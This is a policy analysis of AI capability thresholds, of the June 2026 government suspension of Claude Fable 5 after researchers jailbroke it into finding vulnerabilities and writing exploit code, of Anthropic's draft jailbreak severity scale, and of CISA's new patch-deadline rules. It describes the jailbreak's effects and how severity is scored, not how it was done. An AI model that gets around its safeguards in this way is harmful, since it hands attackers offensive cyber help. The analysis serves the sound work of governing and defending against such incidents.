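| 3 months | 1.8 times as long | About 1/2 |
| 6 months | 3.2 times as long | About 1/4 |
| 12 months | 10 times as long | 1/13 |
| 18 months | 32 times as long | About 1/47 |

Some costs have fallen much faster than average. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

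These trends describe the best or cheapest model available at each date, not one model that keeps improving. A finding that a particular model cannot do something may therefore stay true for years, but a finding that a developer has no dangerous model goes out of date sooner, because the developer keeps training new models. Judgements that a release adds little to what criminals can already do, or that only rich groups can afford to use a model for attacks, also go out of date sooner.

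Review takes up much of the time. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, almost four months after the date the assessment covered. On the current trend, the longest time horizon doubles in that time. The October review is especially exposed to this problem, since Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the low rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

A safety margin gives a developer a predictable amount of time if the trend holds. A developer that acts when its models reach half the dangerous time horizon has 3.6 months before they reach the full horizon, and one that acts at a quarter has 7.2 months. But the trend has changed. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, at which rate horizons grow 1.8-fold in half a year. They now grow 3.2-fold in that time, so a developer that had planned for a doubling between half-yearly tests would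 find its margin too small.

METR's trend is more dependable than its estimate for any single model. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while individual models' horizons changed far more. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remained untested. This is a problem for gates because a developer can predict how fast models will approach a threshold more confidently than it can say how close they are.

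A doubling in hours also does not always mean the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's assumption of a steady relationship between task length and difficulty fits better above 30 minutes, so the problem matters less for the newest models.

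Tests, like their results, become outdated. According to The Decoder, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to exceed a 16-hour time horizon, above which METR's measurements became unreliable. METR has since added harder tasks, but they are expensive to make. Timing two skilled people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of paid expert work. At the current pace, the best models would go from a 27-hour horizon to a 32-hour one in about a month.

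An unchanged model can also become more dangerous after release as people connect it to better tools, so Stelling and colleagues want developers to keep checking their safeguards throughout a model's life. The published trends combine gains from better tools with the release of new models, so they do not show how much any one model gains.

Lower costs matter because they let attackers try more often. Suppose an automated attack costs $10,000 and succeeds 5% of the time, and a year later the price has fallen to a thirteenth of that. $10,000 now buys 13 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49% (1 − 0.95^13). A gang with only $10,000 to spend has become far more dangerous, even though each attempt requires the same ability as before.

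Whether prices fall that fast for users is disputed. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) analysed 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of an unchanged model fell by only about 10% a year. After adjustment for quality, prices fell by about 52%. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer reasoning models use many more tokens. Roodman's measurements apply to an attacker who needs a fixed level of ability and looks for the cheapest model that has it. Zhu's price per task better describes someone who always buys the newest model, who gets better results without paying less.

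### When the threshold itself changes

Thresholds also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes two thresholds that the company had revised since its February report, one for the automation of AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. If the models and the threshold both change between reports, readers cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the danger has grown. CVSS users have the same difficulty comparing scores from different versions, but they can rescore an old flaw under the new rules, whereas outsiders need the developer's data to reassess an old AI model.

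Some revisions make sense, because a threshold written in 2023 may describe a danger badly. But Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Unless a company publishes a list of changes and its reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision improves a commitment or weakens it. Amodei has defended Anthropic's removal of its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, saying the company needs flexibility. He may be right that it needs some, but it needs flexibility most when a model is close to a threshold, which is also when it has the most to gain from moving the threshold.

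A developer could reduce this conflict by applying both the old and new thresholds to the next model. If the model crosses only the old one, the developer would have to explain why crossing it no longer matters.

### Why a release gate can tolerate false alarms

Supporters of capability thresholds can accept most of these criticisms and still defend using thresholds to gate releases. More false alarms are acceptable at a release gate than in a patch queue, because developers rarely have to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and when one has, they usually add safeguards rather than abandon it.

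Suppose precautions for a new model cost $100 million, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $10 billion of harm on average. If the precautions work perfectly, they are worth their cost whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. At exactly 1%, the developer would break even although 99 of 100 alarms would be false. If the precautions prevent only half the harm, the chance has to exceed 2%.

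This is a strong argument for acting when nobody can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. It also makes some disagreements less important. If a plausible crossing is enough to trigger safeguards, METR and Anthropic do not have to agree on whether the July models definitely crossed the early-warning threshold.

But the argument covers only false alarms. A developer may still miss a dangerous model if it uses tests that are too easy or counts a missing survey answer as reassuring, so caution helps only if the developer treats weak evidence as a reason to act.

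False alarms also do harm that the calculation leaves out. Amodei lists the biological safeguards among the measures that have been commercially very costly for Anthropic. OpenAI's limits kept Astra's strongest cyber abilities from many defenders as well as from attackers. The more a precaution costs a company, the more reason it has to raise the threshold or interpret the next result generously, especially if its competitors do not take the same precaution.

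Frequent alarms also make the gate less informative. If developers can never rule out that a new model has crossed a threshold, they will apply the same safeguards to every new model, and the determination will no longer distinguish between models, just as thousands of software flaws share a score of 9.8. That may be acceptable if the safeguards work. However, a blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers (automated filters for dangerous content) that had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it, and that Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons.

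## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and a severity scale for jailbreaks

In June 2026, the US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after its release because researchers had found a way around its safeguards. There was no published rule for how serious such a finding had to be before the government would act. Anthropic, the model's developer, responded by drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS.

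### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive cybersecurity.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report and applied export controls on 12 June, barring foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

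About 100 cybersecurity leaders soon demanded that the government reverse the ban. On 15 June, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reported their argument that the ban disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its own model, GLM-5.2. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks offline.

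### The dispute over how serious it was

The government publicly gave few reasons beyond national security. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. The paper adds that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. This was the first time the US had used such powers to restrict an AI model.

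Anthropic initially described the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only "verbal evidence". A universal jailbreak works on many different forbidden requests, while a narrow one works on only a few.

After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic argued that the technique had not exposed any dangerous ability unique to its new models. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. Every model tested, even the much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It said the reported behaviour fell within this "safety margin".

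These tests are good evidence that the reported results gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic gave no success rates, and a model that finds a flaw once in 50 attempts is less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time. Anthropic also called the behaviour routine defensive work, although it lists exploit development among high-risk uses. The tests covered only what the researchers had obtained from Fable 5, and officials may have worried that the same technique, with more work, would unlock something worse.

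The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the incident. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The Commerce Department had imposed the controls, so CAISI had no obvious reason to favour Anthropic. However, Anthropic's one-sentence summary gives no test results.

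Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it flags harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5's safeguards were already inconvenient for people studying them. When Chris Hughes asked the model for recent jailbreak research for his Resilient Cyber article, a classifier sent him back to Opus 4.8.

### Four axes and five levels

Anthropic outlined its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale on 30 June and published a fuller draft in early July. The scale has five levels. The lowest, CJS-0, is called None or "Informational", and the other four have the same names as the CVSS bands, from Low (CJS-1) to Critical (CJS-4). A rater scores each jailbreak on four axes.

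| Axis | What the rater decides | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The model produces expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or tasks |
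| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

The rater adds the four scores to get an initial level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, is CJS-0.

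If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum sets a minimum level, which raters may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others. The last reason covers a gap in CVSS, which has no formal metric for chains of flaws.

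The minimum protects against someone arguing for a lower level after scoring a serious finding. It protects less against a rater who wants a low result from the start, because that rater can give low scores on the axes. The rule also makes scores that are too low easier to correct than scores that are too high. If an axis score is too low, a colleague can simply raise the final level, but if it is too high, someone has to reopen the axis score.

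CJS departs significantly from CVSS by scoring discoverability. FIRST tells CVSS raters to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw, so publicity doesn't change the base score. A jailbreak's CJS score can rise when someone posts the technique online.

### Log4Shell then and now

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java logging tool. Researchers disclosed the flaw in December 2021, and NIST gave it the maximum CVSS score of 10 (Beraud, 2024).

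Suppose someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could. Anthropic rates this case as more severe than the same discovery today, because attackers would have gained a way into a huge number of systems. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the capability gain is zero because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it, so scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the ratings differ because the tools available to everyone else have improved.

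Log4Shell's CVSS base score is still 10, which is consistent with the 0 under CJS because CVSS rates the danger of a flaw to a system that still has it, while CJS rates what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing options. The optional CVSS metrics give a higher score when working exploit code is public than when none exists, but under CJS, such code can reduce the capability gain to zero.

This approach avoids alarm over a model that repeats what anyone can look up. But the score depends on which tools the rater counts as widely available. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline for AI risk an open question. A rater could compare Fable 5 with public scanners, with other companies' models in ordinary use, or with jailbroken versions of those models. The last comparison would give the lowest score.

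A moving baseline can also hide a growing danger. Suppose five companies release equally capable models that can each find serious new flaws once jailbroken. A rater who counts the other four as available tools would give each jailbreak a capability gain of zero, even though attackers now have five ways to get an ability that nobody had a year earlier. The scale measures what one more jailbreak adds, so a government would need another measure for the total risk.

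### When to score a jailbreak again

Because the baseline changes, a CJS level needs a date and a list of the tools that the rater used for comparison. The draft measures capability gain at the time of assessment but sets no schedule for repeating the assessment. At the current pace of AI progress, a year-old score could be badly out of date.

The axes can also move in opposite directions. Capability gain tends to fall as other tools catch up, while discoverability tends to rise as a technique spreads. Suppose that every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, and follow one jailbreak over two years:

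| Time | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first report | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| One year later | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Two years later | 0 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | CJS-0 |

The sum rises in the first year because far more people can use the jailbreak, even though it now gives each attacker less added capability. That may be reasonable. Once the jailbreak adds no capability at all, its rating drops straight to CJS-0. A developer that never repeated the assessment would miss both changes. One that looked only for improvements in public tools would notice the drop but miss the rise, and a developer has more reason to look for changes that make its own product appear safer.

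### What adding the scores assumes

The axis scores are ordinal, so a 3 is worse than a 2, but not by any defined amount. Adding them assumes that a one-point increase counts the same on every axis and at every level of the scale.

The assumption would be sound if each point multiplied the expected harm by the same factor, which would fit Anthropic's description of the scale as logarithmic in spirit. If every point doubled the harm, for example, a jailbreak with a sum of 8 would be 16 times as serious as one with a sum of 4. But the draft gives no evidence that a point of discoverability multiplies harm as much as a point of capability gain. "Several times" is also a loose description of the gap between levels. One CJS-4 jailbreak is as bad as 27 at CJS-1 if each level is three times as serious as the one below, and as bad as 125 if the factor is five.

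The choice of numbers can decide which of two jailbreaks looks worse. Again using axes from 0 to 4, a secret jailbreak that gives experts a great deal of help but is narrow and hard to use might score 4, 1, 1 and 0, for a sum of 6. A better-known trick that adds little to existing tools might score 1, 1, 2 and 2, which is also 6. The two would get the same initial level wherever the cutoffs between levels are set. If Anthropic had instead numbered the steps of capability gain 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, in the same order, the secret jailbreak would have scored 10 and the trick would still have scored 6.

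Anthropic and its partners could have experts compare jailbreaks in pairs, as CVSS experts have done with software flaws, and check whether the scale's summed scores rank the jailbreaks in the same order as the experts do.

The biggest jump in the scale is between a capability gain of 0 and a capability gain of 1. A jailbreak with the highest score on the other three axes would be CJS-0 if its gain were 0. If its gain were 1, its scores would add up to 13 out of 16, which could put it near the top level. Anthropic and the government disagreed about a similar question in June, namely whether Fable 5 had given anyone more than weaker models could.

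### Whether raters would agree

No published study seems to have measured how often different people give the same jailbreak the same CJS level. Someone should measure this before the levels trigger automatic consequences, since CVSS raters often disagreed even with their own earlier ratings.

The rule about zero is a particular worry because few participants in the 2024 survey correctly applied a similar CVSS rule for flaws with no impact. If 70% of raters gave a borderline jailbreak a capability gain of 1 and 30% gave it 0, two raters picked at random would disagree 42% of the time about whether to continue scoring.

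Raters could also confuse two of the axes. Capability gain concerns the attacker's skill in hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns their skill in using language models. Anthropic explains the difference, but an unreliable technique can lose points on both. If only one in ten of its outputs works, capability gain falls because an expert has to pick out the working one, and ease may fall because the attacker has to keep trying. One rater might deduct points twice for the same weakness, and another only once.

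A first test would be easy to run because Anthropic's appendix already contains worked examples. A researcher could remove the scores, ask 30 security professionals who have not seen the appendix to score the descriptions, and compare their answers. Half the group could receive a fixed list of comparison tools. If that half agreed with each other much more often than the other half did, the choice of baseline would be the main source of disagreement, and Anthropic could fix much of the problem by publishing such a list.

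### Developers scoring their own models

Anthropic invites outside researchers to report possible Fable 5 jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and reviews the reports itself. It plans to use the severity scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe class, it promises to begin preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity", and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

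The promise lets the developer control when the countdown starts, since a developer that disputes a jailbreak's severity can delay the confirmation that triggers it. Under CISA's 2019 directive, by contrast, CISA's own scan started the countdown.

Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Yet none of the four axes records whether attackers are using a jailbreak. For software flaws, evidence of actual attacks predicted later exploitation much better than severity scores did. A rater could raise a jailbreak's level because attackers are using it, but the draft does not include this in its examples of reasons to raise the level.

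The CVSS record did not show vendors playing down their own flaws, which is some reassurance about self-scoring. But a vendor that rates its own flaw Critical leaves its customers with an urgent repair, while an AI developer that rates a jailbreak Critical may give the government a reason to suspend its product. Outsiders can check a vendor's CVSS answers against a public description of the flaw, but they usually cannot check a jailbreak rating, because publishing the technique would help attackers.

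Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who find jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them, and that AI needs the kind of disclosure system that software security built decades ago. If researchers keep their findings to themselves, a developer's list of scored jailbreaks will be incomplete, however carefully the developer scores them.

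CNAS would give the job to the government. It proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency take in reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it against models from across the industry and judge its severity. CNAS also suggests four axes, but they differ from Anthropic's:

- Universality: whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields
- Depth: whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's extended work
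- Unlocks: how dangerous the resulting content is, taking into account what people can already get elsewhere
- Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique

The CJS scale has no direct counterpart to CNAS's question about depth. Depth matters because a jailbreak that lasts through hours of an agent's work can do more than one that produces a single forbidden answer. Government testers would also have no product to protect, and they could examine techniques that must stay secret. But they would work for the same government that decides whether to restrict a model, so they could face political pressure over their ratings. If both sides rated each jailbreak and published their four scores, readers could at least see where the two sides differed.

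In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. As an industry body, the Forum is broader than a single company, but it represents AI developers, so its involvement does not meet Hughes's demand that someone independent of them maintain the scale.

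### Why have a scale at all

Anthropic concedes that any method of scoring jailbreaks will be imperfect. It still argues for a shared scale because developers have no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments have no agreed way to decide when to act. Both problems will grow as more companies release models with strong cyber abilities.

On 12 June, a severity scale would probably not have made the two sides agree, but they would have known that they disagreed about capability gain. Anthropic would have scored it at or near zero, while an official who thought that Fable 5 found flaws more reliably than weaker models could have scored it higher. They could then have tested the weaker models on the same tasks before deciding what to do. Instead, the tests came after the suspension, and the review took about two weeks.

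The government could also have said in advance which levels would lead it to consider a suspension. Developers would then know what to prepare for, and customers who depend on a model for defence would have some idea how likely they were to lose it. But such a rule would turn the CJS scale into a gate, and arguments over a single point of capability gain would become arguments over whether a product stays on the market. A safer first use of the scale would be to let a high level trigger an urgent joint test and temporary limits on the affected cyber functions. The government would then decide on a full suspension once it had the results.

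## Alternatives to a single severity threshold

Using a single score to decide what to do requires combining several facts, such as how much damage an attack would do and how easy it is to carry out. A decision table keeps these facts separate and assigns an action to each combination. Another option is to estimate the probability of harm and weigh it against the downsides of acting. CISA now uses a decision table for software flaws, and researchers have started to estimate the probability of harm for AI models.

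### Decision trees that end in an action

CISA (2022) published its own version of SSVC, the decision tree that Spring and colleagues proposed, with five decision points:

- Exploitation status: whether attackers are already using the flaw
- Technical impact: how much control an attacker gains
- Automatability: whether an attacker can automate the attack
- Mission prevalence: how much the organisation's essential work depends on the software
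- Public well-being impact: how badly a compromised system could hurt people

The answers lead to one of four outcomes, which SecurityWeek summarises. Under Track, staff patch the flaw on their normal schedule. Under Track*, they keep to that schedule but may need to watch the flaw more closely for changes. Under Attend, supervisors get involved and staff patch the flaw sooner than normal. Under Act, the organisation's leaders get involved too, and staff patch the flaw as soon as possible.

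A decision tree has no weights, so its designers choose an outcome for each branch instead of deciding how many points of impact are worth one point of exploitability. The two judgements are similar, but the choice of outcomes is easier to inspect and change. An organisation that thinks one branch is too lenient can change that branch alone, whereas changing one weight in the CVSS formula would alter the scores of hundreds of vectors.

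However, a deadline of "as soon as possible" is hard to audit. To hold agencies to a decision tree, CISA had to replace the four outcomes with deadlines in days.

### The 2021 directive did not depend on CVSS

CISA's 2026 directive revoked two older ones, and only the 2019 directive set deadlines by CVSS severity band. Under the 2021 directive, BOD 22-01, a flaw's CVSS score had no effect on its deadline. Once CISA listed a flaw in the KEV catalog, agencies had two weeks to fix it, or six months if its CVE identifier dated from before 2021. CISA could shorten these periods in an emergency. Some accounts mistakenly treat both directives as CVSS rules. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), for example, describes BOD 22-01 as relying primarily on the KEV catalog and CVSS scoring.

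The purpose of the rule was to move away from CVSS. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021) reports that 10,342 of the 18,358 flaws industry partners identified in 2020 were High or Critical, or about 28 a day. Attackers had used only about 4% of all known flaws, and some of those were Medium or Low. The first version of the catalog contained 290 flaws.

The confusion may have arisen because BOD 22-01 did not replace the 2019 directive. Agencies had to follow both for more than four years, so a vulnerability on an internet-facing server could have one deadline based on its CVSS score and another based on the catalog.

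### Four questions and 16 combinations

The new directive, BOD 26-04 of 10 June 2026, has four questions with two possible answers each, for 16 combinations. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* reproduces all 16. An asset is publicly exposed if untrusted people can reach it over a public network such as the internet. A flaw is automatable if attackers can reliably automate everything from finding targets to breaking in. Its impact is total if an attacker gains full control of the software or can read all the information on the system.

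| Publicly exposed | Automatable | Impact | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
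| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic triage |

"Next system upgrade" means the asset's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. Forensic triage means checking whether an attacker has already broken in. CISA added it because a patch generally does not remove an attacker who is already inside, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*. According to Inside Privacy's summary, CISA's guidance is to collect the evidence before patching and finish a triage report within 72 hours of the KEV listing.

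Secondary accounts disagree about the top tier. Tenable writes that three days and forensic triage apply to every flaw in the catalog that gives total control, whether or not the asset is exposed or the attack automatable. The second row of the table contradicts this, because such a flaw gets 14 days if neither condition holds. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, gave a simpler rule in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. It requires a patch within three days for flaws with three or more of the four attributes, which matches the table exactly.

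The number of attributes a flaw has does not determine the longer deadlines. A flaw whose only attribute is a KEV listing has a 14-day deadline, while one whose only attribute is total impact can wait for the next upgrade.

The table also gives severity less influence than the other questions. For each question, eight pairs of combinations differ only in that answer. Changing the KEV answer changes the number of days in seven of the eight pairs. Changing the exposure answer or the automation answer does so in six, and changing the impact from partial to total does so in four.

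CISA's earlier SSVC tree covered the organisation's mission and public well-being, but the table leaves both out. An exposed test server and an exposed payroll database therefore get the same deadline for the same flaw. Leaving them out makes the rule easier to apply and audit, but an agency still has to decide which system to repair first.

### One 9.8 flaw under three directives

The remote-access server flaw from the first section scores 9.8. Its impact is total, and attackers could probably automate the attack because it needs no account and no click from a user. The table compares the flaw's deadlines under the three directives.

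| Server and KEV status | 2019 directive (severity band) | 2021 directive (KEV) | 2026 directive (four questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, not in KEV | 15 days | None | 3 days |
| Exposed, in KEV | 15 days | 2 weeks | 3 days and forensic triage |
| Internal, not in KEV | None | None | 60 days |
| Internal, in KEV | None | 2 weeks | 3 days and forensic triage |

Under the 2019 directive, the flaw had the same deadline before and after attackers began to use it, and CISA left internal systems to each agency's policy. The 2021 directive covered internal systems but set no deadline until CISA had evidence of an attack. Under the new rule, the same 9.8 score can lead to a deadline of 3 days or 60 days. If attackers could not automate the attack, an agency could leave an unlisted flaw with that score unpatched on an internal server until the next upgrade.

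Some milder flaws have become more urgent. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet read a small amount of protected data can score 5.3, which is Medium, and the 2019 directive set no deadline for Medium flaws. If attackers can automate the attack, an agency now has 14 days to fix the flaw on an exposed server, one day less than it used to have for a Critical flaw. If the flaw is added to the KEV catalog, the agency has three days.

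The deadline also changes with the facts. An agency can gain time by taking a server off the internet, which is often a sensible response in itself. This avoids one problem with changing scores, because the new deadline follows from a change in the danger rather than a second analyst's opinion.

### What CISA found at one agency

CISA tested the new rule on data from one large agency. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, Butera told reporters that 1% of the agency's vulnerabilities fell into the three-day window and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tenable gives the second figure as over 60%, and AFCEA reports the results as if they covered all federal agencies. The analysis is CISA's own, and an agency with more systems on the internet could have a much larger share in the three-day window.

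The result supports CISA's argument that agencies can repair the worst flaws faster by postponing the rest, but it does not show that they can meet the three-day deadline. CISA's officials cited a Verizon report in which organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full repair was 43 days.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. This is compatible with the 1% figure, since an agency whose scanners find 5,000 new cases a month would have about 50 three-day deadlines. Butera replied to such doubts that CISA chose three days over 24 hours because it believed agencies could manage three days.

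CISA gave agencies 180 days, until 7 December 2026, before the deadlines become binding, so there is no record yet of how many deadlines agencies meet or how many attacks they avoid. FedRAMP (2026) requires cloud companies to adopt matching rules by the same date.

### Late listings, unknown exposure and disputed answers

A KEV listing may come too late to help. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) quotes Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, who wrote that for widely used internet-facing products, the time defenders can wait for confirmed exploitation "is shrinking". CISA's figures from 2021 already showed that attackers used 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. CISA also lists a flaw only if it has a clear remedy, so a flaw under attack can be missing from the catalog.

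The table compensates for this on exposed systems, where an automatable flaw with total impact must be fixed within three days even if CISA has not listed it. Internal systems have less protection. Suppose an agency has 60 days to repair an internal server and plans to do it on day 50. Attackers start using the flaw on day 10, and CISA lists it on day 30. For those 20 days, the agency complies with the rule while attackers use the flaw elsewhere.

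Each agency must determine for itself which of its systems are exposed, and the data are poor. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) reports that many agencies had blocked the addresses CISA scans them from, and that CISA's dashboard for tracking their security depends on agencies to update it. Agencies that do not report automatically must send CISA exposure data every seven days, so a server could go online, become subject to a three-day deadline and miss it before CISA learned that it was exposed.

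According to Automox, a company that sells patching software, CISA treats an asset as exposed unless the agency that owns it can prove otherwise. This is a good default because it gives agencies a reason to improve their records, but it can't help with a server that an agency has forgotten it owns.

People also have to answer the questions on automation and impact. CISA says it publishes these answers for every CVE, but Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* found them for only 45.8%. His company, VulnCheck, sells the missing answers. If his count is right, agencies must answer the questions themselves for more than half of all CVEs or pay someone else to do it.

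Raters could disagree about the impact of the n8n flaw from December 2025, which let someone with an account run code with the n8n program's own privileges. The impact is total under CERT/CC's definition, which is based on control of the software that contains the flaw. But the directive refers to control of the vulnerable asset, and if that asset is the whole server, control of n8n alone may count as partial. Raters could also disagree about whether attackers can automate an attack that requires an account. Before CISA listed the flaw, the deadline for an exposed server would have been 3, 14 or 60 days, depending on these two answers. The disagreement over impact resembles the one over Scope that split the flaw's CVSS scores.

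Still, raters have fewer chances to disagree. If two raters agree on each question 90% of the time, independently of the other questions, they will give identical answers to both the automation and impact questions 81% of the time, but to all eight CVSS base metrics only 43% of the time. Some disagreements don't change the deadline, which for an unlisted flaw on an internal system is the same whether the impact is partial or total. But in other cases, a single different answer can cut the deadline from 14 days to 3.

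### How to derive a cutoff from costs

CISA does not explain in its table why a given combination gets 14 days and not 20. A standard result from decision theory instead bases the decision on how bad each of two possible mistakes would be. A false alarm means acting when no harm was coming, and a miss means failing to act when it was. Let p be the probability that harm will occur if nobody acts, and assume that acting prevents it.

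- Expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_false alarm
- Expected cost of not acting = p × C_miss

It is better to act when the second is larger, that is, when p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Adding p × C_false alarm to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the cutoff:

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

Suppose a repair costs 1 unit and a successful attack costs 1,000. The company pays for the repair whether or not an attack was coming, so a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 999 more than repairing would have. The company should therefore repair the flaw when the probability of an attack is above 1 / (1 + 999), or 0.1%. At a probability of 0.2%, the expected cost of error is 1.998 units for waiting and 0.998 for repairing, so it should repair. At 0.05%, the expected cost of error is 0.4995 for waiting and 0.9995 for repairing, so it should wait.

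The formula also gives the cost ratio implied by an existing rule. A team that repairs every flaw with an EPSS probability of at least 8.8% is treating a miss as costing about ten times as much as a needless repair (91.2 / 8.8). But EPSS estimates the chance of an attack somewhere in the world. If such an attack has a 1% chance of reaching and breaching a particular company, a flaw scored at 8.8% has a 0.088% chance of leading to a breach there, just under the cutoff of 0.1%.

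The calculation assumes that the team has time for every repair that passes. If not, the team should start with the repairs that prevent the most expected harm per hour of work.

### Why a severity label does not fit the formula

The formula requires a probability, but a label such as High only ranks a case above Medium and below Critical. The table shows three sets of probabilities that all fit this ranking.

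| Label | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.2% |
| Medium | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| High | 0.02% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Critical | 0.08% | 1% | 10% |
| Labels that justify acting at a cutoff of 0.1% | None | High and Critical | All four |

Anyone who acts on High and Critical ratings is assuming something like set B, usually without checking. Numbering the labels from 1 to 4 does not help, because a 3 out of 4 does not mean a 75% probability.

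Analysts can use past data to estimate a probability for each label, but they have to keep the estimate up to date. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's data, 0.16% of the flaws that scored 9.8 in 2025 were later added to the KEV catalog, compared with 0.28% in early 2026. Under a rule to act when the probability of being added is above 0.2%, a score of 9.8 would have justified waiting in 2025 and acting in early 2026, though both rates are based on only a few cases.

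The CVSS base score combines how easy an attack is, which affects p, with how much damage it would do, which belongs in C_miss. Someone who reads the score as a likelihood and then multiplies it by the damage counts the damage twice.

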